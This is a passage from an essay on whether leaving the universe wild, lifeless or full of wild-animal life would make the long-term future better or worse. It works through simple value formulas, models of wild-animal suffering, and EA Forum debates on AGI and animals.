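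Some environmental philosophers would go further and keep the whole cosmos much as it is. They value natural processes even where there is no life, since those processes created everything in the universe. Baum and Owe are sceptical. They think turning Earth into another dead planet would be almost unthinkable, and turning other planets into Earths or something better still would be clearly good.

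### Leaving places lifeless or filling them with life

Making other planets like Earth would create living wilderness where there was none. An asteroid stays lifeless if people leave it alone, but an ecosystem on another world would need people who wanted it and were prepared to pay for it, perhaps for a very long time.

*Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?* (Tomasik 2014) describes three ways wild animals might spread beyond Earth. People could terraform planets, making them enough like Earth for plants and animals to live there, send out microbes in the hope that life would take hold somewhere, or run virtual worlds whose simulated inhabitants might count as animals. In a guest post for Animal Charity Evaluators, Tomasik estimates that terraforming would take thousands to hundreds of thousands of years, if it is possible at all. He also points out that terraforming assumes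 biological life will still be in charge, which the rise of machine intelligence makes less certain.

In *AGI & Animals Symposium* (2026), a debate on the EA Forum, one participant roughly estimated a 0.1 per cent chance, or perhaps much less, that AI outside human control would choose to spread animals to other planets. The participant thought AI friendly to humans was at least ten times as likely to terraform planets, but still unlikely to do so. The participant also expects ideas that favour wild animals to lose popularity once machines can do what ecosystems now do for people, because biodiversity will then be less useful.

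Another participant objected that people can keep an ethical priority even when it isn't useful. Deep ecology, which values living nature apart from its uses, might be built into a powerful AI system and stay there. The first participant agreed this was entirely possible, but doubted it because few people at AI companies are committed ecologists. The objector also suggested that people might make "Pet Planets" for their own entertainment.

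Another objection was that terraforming requires extremely capable AI, which is also the hardest kind to control, so AI would have escaped human control in most futures with terraformed planets. This could be true without changing the forecast. Suppose 95 per cent of possible futures have uncontrolled AI and 0.1 per cent of those include terraforming, while 1 per cent of human-favourable futures do. Most terraforming then happens under uncontrolled AI, but the chance of terraforming in a human-favourable future is still 1 per cent.

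In *AGI & Animals* (2026), Aidan Kankyoku suggested that people who settled other planets would be more likely to take factory farming with them than nature. Tristan Katz replied that settlers would have good reasons to bring ecosystems, such as maintaining a breathable atmosphere, and that some wild animals would probably come too. His argument is plausible for early settlements that depend on living things for air, but less so for a civilisation that can make air with machines. Even settlers who needed plants might not need animals.

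A commenter on *Wild animal welfare in the far future* doubts there will be much terraforming, because O'Neill cylinders (enormous rotating space stations with landscapes inside) would be easier to build. People would choose what lived in the cylinders, so the forests there would be more like parks than wilderness.

Some people want wild nature to spread. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* says people may want to create nature preserves and rainforests throughout the universe, and calls this "a great goal". It suggests doing this without animal suffering, perhaps by turning the animals into peaceful herbivores. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people want to preserve nature exactly as it is. Campaigns to save species favour pandas over giant earwigs, and with good enough technology people might redesign parasitic wasps to lay their eggs in plants instead of living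 prey. A future could therefore have nature everywhere but very little living wilderness, because people had altered so much of it to suit themselves.

In *If AGI goes well for humans, will it go well for (wild) animals?* (2026), Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a researcher at the charity Wild Animal Initiative, expects less intervention. He thinks that if advanced AI goes well for humans, it will probably be because the AI adopts values close to those of an average person today, and most people pay little attention to how wild animals fare. He gives such a future only about a 30 per cent chance of going well for animals. That figure also covers farmed animals and leaves open whether ecosystems will spread, but it suggests that if people did take nature to other planets, they might well leave it alone.

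For living wilderness to fill even a tenth of the universe, a fairly large and powerful group would have to want it almost everywhere, whereas most surveys suggest that people want it in some places. The group would also have to outbid everyone with other plans for the same stars, or get a veto that their opponents couldn't turn against them. A rule that let any minority block the development of a lifeless planet would also let people who worry about animal suffering block a new rainforest there. A few per cent seems a reasonable estimate of the chance that wilderness will fill that much of the universe, though any estimate is a guess. Small projects are much more likely, because a single enthusiast who owned a suitable planet could start one.

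## What a future with much wilderness would be worth

Suppose people do leave a large share of the universe wild, even though that seems unlikely. Call the share s. Let g be the value of a unit of resources that people use, and w the value of a wild unit. If value is linear in resources, the future is worth

V = (1 − s)g + s·w.

Take g = 1 for now, which means that people make the best possible use of whatever they don't leave wild.

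On a welfare view, only what is good or bad for conscious beings matters. Lifeless wilderness, such as an untouched asteroid, contains no such beings, so it has w = 0. Leaving 30 per cent of resources untouched therefore lowers the future's value by 30 per cent, to 0.7, which is still mostly-great. The value would fall to a millionth of the best only if people left all but a millionth of resources untouched.

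If a future loses value only in proportion to what is missing, its value is the opposite of fragile. But a single gap in people's values could still make s enormous, for instance if they saw no point in settling galaxies they would never visit. Moorhouse and MacAskill count about 20 billion galaxies that civilisation could affect, so on a linear view an ideal society that stayed in the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. That supports the weak fragility thesis but not the strong one, since a galaxy full of excellent lives is far from worthless. On a bounded view, where value has an upper limit, the same society would lose almost nothing if one galaxy were enough to nearly reach that limit.

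Living wilderness can be worse than nothing if wild animals suffer more than they enjoy life. If a wild unit is worth −b and g = 1, the formula becomes V = 1 − s(1 + b), which reaches zero at s = 1/(1 + b).

| Value of a wild unit (w) | V if 10% is wild | V if 30% is wild | Share that brings V down to 0.5 | Share that brings V down to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 100% | none |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 50% | 100% |
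| −0.1 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 45% | 91% |
| −1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 25% | 50% |
| −5 | 0.40 | −0.80 | 8% | 17% |
| −100 | −9.1 | −29.3 | 0.5% | 1% |

If b is 0.1, people could give nine-tenths of the universe to wild animals and the future would still be slightly better than extinction. If b is 5, giving them a sixth would cancel out everything good. Few futures in this model are worth just above zero. With b at 5, a future with 16 per cent living wilderness is worth 0.04, which is still an enormous amount of good. At 17 per cent, the future is worse than extinction.

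A large b is harder to reach than the table suggests, though. Earth catches about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. If people kept a whole star system wild for the sake of one living planet, nearly all the star's energy would go to lifeless wilderness. Even if the light that fell on the planet did a thousand times as much harm as the good people could have done with it, b for the whole system would be less than a millionth. b could be 5 only if somebody surrounded the star with ecosystems, in orbiting habitats or in simulations. On a welfare view, leaving stars alone is therefore very unlikely to ruin the future, though filling their surroundings with wild animals might.

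### Whether wild animals' lives are bad on balance

Many animals have far more young than can survive. A sea turtle may have hundreds, and most die early, often because something eats them. If the typical animal is born, suffers and dies almost at once, its life seems bad.

In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng modeled how evolution distributes feelings and concluded that suffering should exceed enjoyment for the average wild animal. *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer* (Zach Freitas-Groff, 2019) points out that writers often cite several sources for this claim, all of which cite Ng. Freitas-Groff, then publishing as Groff, also found a mistake in the model, which he and Ng corrected in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom* (Groff and Ng, 2019).

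In the model, animals that manage to reproduce feel enjoyment and animals that fail suffer. Both feelings have a biological cost, and natural selection favours the largest contrast between success and failure that the budget allows. Suppose n animals fail for each one that succeeds, and each extra unit of cost buys less feeling than the one before. In Groff and Ng's illustration, each successful animal's enjoyment is then ln K and each failing animal's suffering is ln(K/n), where

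K = (αM + 1)(n + 1)/2.

M is the average budget per animal, and α reflects how much feeling a unit of that budget produces. Because n appears in the suffering term, each failure is less painful when failure is frequent, since severe suffering would use too much of the budget if nearly every animal went through it.

Suppose nine animals fail for each one that succeeds. If αM is 1, the successful animal's enjoyment is 2.30 and the other nine suffer 0.11 each, or 0.95 in total, so there is more enjoyment than suffering. If αM is 3, the enjoyment is 3.00, but the nine suffer 0.80 each, or 7.19 in total. Suffering exceeds enjoyment once αM rises above about 1.4. Groff and Ng similarly suggest that suffering is more likely to predominate in animals with more intense experiences. They conclude that the model doesn't settle whether there is more enjoyment or suffering overall.

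Lukas Gloor argues in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* (2026) that we can learn little from such models. Pain makes an animal protect its body, and a turtle that survives infancy will need its flippers for another fifty years or more. Evolution won't delay turtles' capacity for pain until the dangerous early stage is over, so hatchlings may feel pain fully even though most of them are about to die. Hunger can't fade with repetition, because an animal that got used to it would stop looking for food. An animal in chronic pain can often still breed, but one in constant bliss would probably stop doing what it needs to survive.

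Most of these points make a negative w more likely. But Gloor thinks people should either stay uncertain or rely on more direct evidence, such as studies of how individual animals live.

The size of b also depends on how much small animals count. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that there are at least a hundred million insects and spiders for every human. A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons and a person about 86 billion. If an animal's importance is proportional to its number of neurons, the fly counts for about a 600,000th as much as the person. If importance is proportional to the square root of that number, the fly counts for about an 800th as much.

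Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a civilisation like today's that spreads through space and takes its animals along. The total came out positive when they weighted animals by neuron count and negative when they used its square root. They warn that changing any of several other shaky assumptions could reverse the result. Eckerström Liedholm thinks wild animals' experiences are somewhat more likely to be bad than good on balance, which seems a fair reading of the evidence, but nobody has a good estimate of b.

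### Whether good lives can make up for the suffering

Dickens argues that b is less than 1 because animals suffer as a side effect of natural selection, whereas people who wanted good lives would arrange their resources to produce as much good as possible. He therefore expects a universe that people had optimised for flourishing to contain more good than a universe full of nature would contain bad. He thinks this would be true even if the optimised universe were filled with minds like ours rather than matter arranged purely for pleasure, especially if those minds had bodies that needed much less energy.

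If he is right, living wilderness would have to cover more than half of everything before the future became worse than extinction. The argument is good as long as people optimise their own share. If they spend it on things that do little good, g falls, and much less wilderness is needed to cancel out that good. MacAskill estimates that a surviving humanity will achieve 5 to 10 per cent of the best feasible value. If g is 0.05, the low end of that range, and b is only 0.1, a future with 30 per cent living wilderness is worth 0.005, and one with more than a third is worth less than zero.

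On a welfare view, the closest wilderness comes to a version of Yudkowsky's three minds is the case of people who love forests and have every human value except concern for wild animals. They could make a future that was wonderful for themselves but worse than nothing overall, which would support the strong fragility thesis. But if they used their own share of the universe well, b would have to be at least 9 for wilderness in a tenth of the universe to make the whole future worse than nothing, and at least 99 for wilderness in a hundredth. Such an outcome is possible but improbable, because b would have to be so high and people are likely to create little living wilderness.

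The calculation assumes that happiness in one place can make up for suffering in another. People with suffering-focused views, who give priority to preventing suffering, often deny this, because a person's happiness in one galaxy does nothing for an animal being eaten alive in another.

Andreas Mogensen sets out a more formal argument in *The weight of suffering* (2022), with two main premises. The first is that however many good lives we add to a population, the result is worse if we also add enough lives that are not worth living, even if those lives are only slightly bad. The second is roughly that a large enough number of terrible lives is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. It follows that there is some depth of suffering that no amount of wellbeing can compensate for.

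Someone who accepts this can't give b a fixed value, because enough deep suffering makes V negative however small s is. The strong fragility thesis would then be true, but not mainly because of wilderness. Terrible suffering among people would have the same effect, so a future with no wild animals could also be worse than extinction.

Mogensen's conclusion also makes it much more important whether wilderness is living or lifeless. Eckerström Liedholm points out that Earth can't have fewer than zero animals, while the number of planets that people could seed with life is very large. For anyone who puts suffering first, spreading life to other planets could therefore do far more harm than improvements on Earth could offset.

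### Whether wild nature has value of its own

Many people think nature matters for reasons other than welfare. The best-known argument for this view comes from Richard Routley (later Richard Sylvan), who attacked human-centred ethics in *Is there a need for a new, an environmental ethic* (1973). In his example, the last person alive sets out to destroy as much of nature as he can. He seems to be doing something wrong, even though no human will ever miss what he destroys.

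In some versions he causes a great deal of suffering, which would explain why people condemn him. In The Ethics Centre's *Thought experiment*, he kills every animal, plant and microbe painlessly, so this explanation no longer applies. If wild animals' lives are bad on balance, a welfare view even implies that he benefits them. Anyone who still condemns him must think that something besides the balance of happiness and suffering matters.

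The implications for w are less clear. People may be judging the man's character, since wanting to wipe out all life for no reason is horrible. His case is also about destroying nature that already exists, and someone could think it wrong to burn down the last forest but see no reason to plant forests on a million other planets. Even if the case shows that w is above zero, it might be only slightly above. If w is 0.001, leaving 30 per cent of resources wild still loses almost 30 per cent of the value.

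The reasons people give for valuing wild places tend to apply to particular places. An article in The Conversation that retells Routley's case compares the destroyers to vandals who wreck every great museum, and adds that places such as the Great Barrier Reef are part of a community's heritage. These are good reasons to protect the reef, but they are weaker reasons to keep vast amounts of wilderness. A thousand copies of the same painting wouldn't make a museum a thousand times more valuable, and a galaxy that no one has ever visited isn't part of anyone's heritage.

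The value of biodiversity has the same limit. Morrow (2023), in *Towards a Consensus on the Intrinsic Value of Biodiversity*, argues that the variety of species has value beyond its usefulness. She means this in a deliberately weak sense, which doesn't imply that biodiversity has moral standing or that people have duties directly to it. The value lies in the variety, not the number of organisms, so a second living planet would add value of this kind only if different species had evolved there.

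One of Morrow's arguments is about moral risk. If people treat biodiversity as valuable and it isn't, they waste some money, but if they treat it as worthless and are wrong, they make a serious moral mistake. This argument is persuasive for conservation on Earth, where the downsides are mostly practical. It doesn't apply to a universe in which overvaluing nature could also be a serious moral mistake, because protecting a galaxy might mean that trillions of people never get to live there, or that trillions of animals suffer.

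Suppose that Earth's wild nature is worth a tenth as much as everything else people could do with the universe. They could secure all of that value by looking after one planet, and would give up almost nothing else to do so. Leaving another 30 per cent of the universe wild would still mean giving up 30 per cent of the value of everything else. A view like this supports neither fragility thesis unless people neglect Earth, and even then they lose only about a tenth of the total value.

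In *The Preservation of Natural Value in the Solar System*, the philosopher Holmes Rolston (1986) argues that lifeless places can have natural value, and he asks people not to think of Mars as a failed Earth. He wants them to preserve what he calls projects of formed integrity, meaning places that natural processes have given a distinctive character. He judges a place by whether it seems to deserve a proper name for what it is, by how extreme, historically rich, active or beautiful it is, and by whether seeing it would change how people think. He would let engineers simulate a nuclear meltdown on the Moon's Mare Imbrium but not in the crater Tycho, which is of more historical interest.

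Rolston's rules protect the most remarkable places and leave a great deal available for use. He thinks every rock and cloud has some baseline value because nature's creativity produced it, but he considers this value too widespread and slight to guide decisions.

Even a substantial baseline value wouldn't make lifeless wilderness any less costly on the scale used here, because the zero point is extinction. If humanity died out, all those rocks would still be there. Suppose a unit of untouched rock is worth 0.2 and a unit in human use is worth 1. Extinction leaves a universe worth 0.2, and a future with 30 per cent lifeless wilderness is worth 0.76. On a scale from extinction at 0 to full use at 1, that future scores

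(0.76 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.7,

exactly as it would if rock were worth nothing. The same is true for any value of rock below that of human use.

If untouched rock is worth more than human use of it, using a galaxy makes the universe worse than extinction would have left it. An environmentalist who wanted most of the reachable universe kept as a nature preserve, as in Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, would have to believe something like this.

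On such a view, people who shared every other value but didn't care enough about untouched places would create a future worse than extinction just by spreading out. This would support the strong fragility thesis, on which one missing value is enough to make the future that bad. But probably few environmentalists would agree that an empty universe is better than one full of flourishing people, and this implication makes the view much less appealing. For anyone who values good lives more than barren rock, a preserve in which some people still lived well would support only the weak thesis.

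### Whether a future good for people would be good for animals

In March 2026, the EA Forum debated the claim that if artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes well for humans, it will go well for animals. AGI means AI that matches or surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. In the *AGI and animals discussion thread*, one participant noticed slightly more votes against the claim than for it, and a large gap where people who mostly agreed would have been.

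Another voter thought AGI might equally well help wild animals or lead people to create biospheres on other planets. This voter expected the overall effect on wild animals to be bad, because new biospheres could multiply their suffering many times over. Jim Buhler declined to lean either way, arguing that any forecast leaves out considerations that could reverse it.

Eckerström Liedholm's estimate of about 30 per cent depends on his definition of going well, which requires animals to have a clearly better balance of good and bad experiences than they do today, and more good than bad overall. He started from even odds and moved down, mainly because he expects successful AI to reflect the values of average people today. He thinks things could go better if people's values keep improving, or if animals benefit by accident, as they might if meat grown from cells replaced animal farming.

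We can infer little about V from his estimate, because it concerns how well animals live, not how many there are. Suppose people filled nearly every reachable galaxy with the best possible lives but kept one forest of miserable mice. That future would fail his test, but on most welfare views it would still be close to the best feasible one.

Dickens arrived at 70 per cent, in a post that he described as speculation. He gives a 30 per cent chance that AI progress turns out to be slow or that humanity deliberately holds back. In those cases there might be time for a deep solution to the problem of giving AI the right goals, such as having it act on people's reflective values, and he puts the chance that this would be good for animals at 80 per cent. He gives another 15 per cent to the possibility that something like today's methods works. He has no idea whether that would be good for animals,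 so he gives it even odds. The other 55 per cent, which he leaves out, consists mostly of futures where AI kills everyone, along with some where nothing dramatic happens. The result is

(0.30 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.5) / (0.30 + 0.15) = 0.70.

Dickens's answer depends most on the 80 per cent, and would be 50 per cent if that figure were. The 80 per cent reflects his confidence that people who thought for long enough would care about all sentient beings. Carlsmith and others question this kind of hope that people's values would converge. Dickens's own estimate is 50 per cent if a successful AI follows people's present values, so he and Eckerström Liedholm disagree less about animals than about whose values will guide the AI.

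### Reshaping nature so that animals suffer less

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live freely and happily, Earth is an "untrammelled natural paradise", and animals hardly suffer. Nature as it is now couldn't provide both the paradise and the lack of suffering, because wild animals starve, catch parasites and eat one another. Somebody would have to change the animals or the way they live.

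The philosopher David Pearce has proposed doing this thoroughly, by redesigning animals' brains so that different degrees of wellbeing motivate them instead of pain. Less ambitious versions would control disease or limit how many young each animal has. If people reshaped living wilderness so that a unit of it was worth 0.2 instead of −5, a future with 30 per cent of its resources in that state would be worth 0.76 instead of −0.80. None of the other changes considered here would raise the future's value as much while giving up as little of what people want.

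The result would probably no longer be wilderness, which the US Wilderness Act of 1964 describes as land "untrammeled by man". If people redesigned the animals once and then left them alone, natural selection would continue, and pain would probably return if it helped animals survive. To prevent that, people would have to supervise every generation, which would make the land more like a huge and beautiful garden than a wilderness.

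How much that matters depends on why they wanted wilderness. A garden can have at least as many species as a jungle, so it could keep all the value that Morrow finds in variety. It could also please everyone who likes to look at forests. But it would disappoint people who value nature because nobody controls it, and they might prefer to keep the suffering. They don't have to choose between preventing suffering and leaving nature uncontrolled on planets that have no life yet, because if people leave those planets alone, nothing there will suffer and nobody will have to manage anything.
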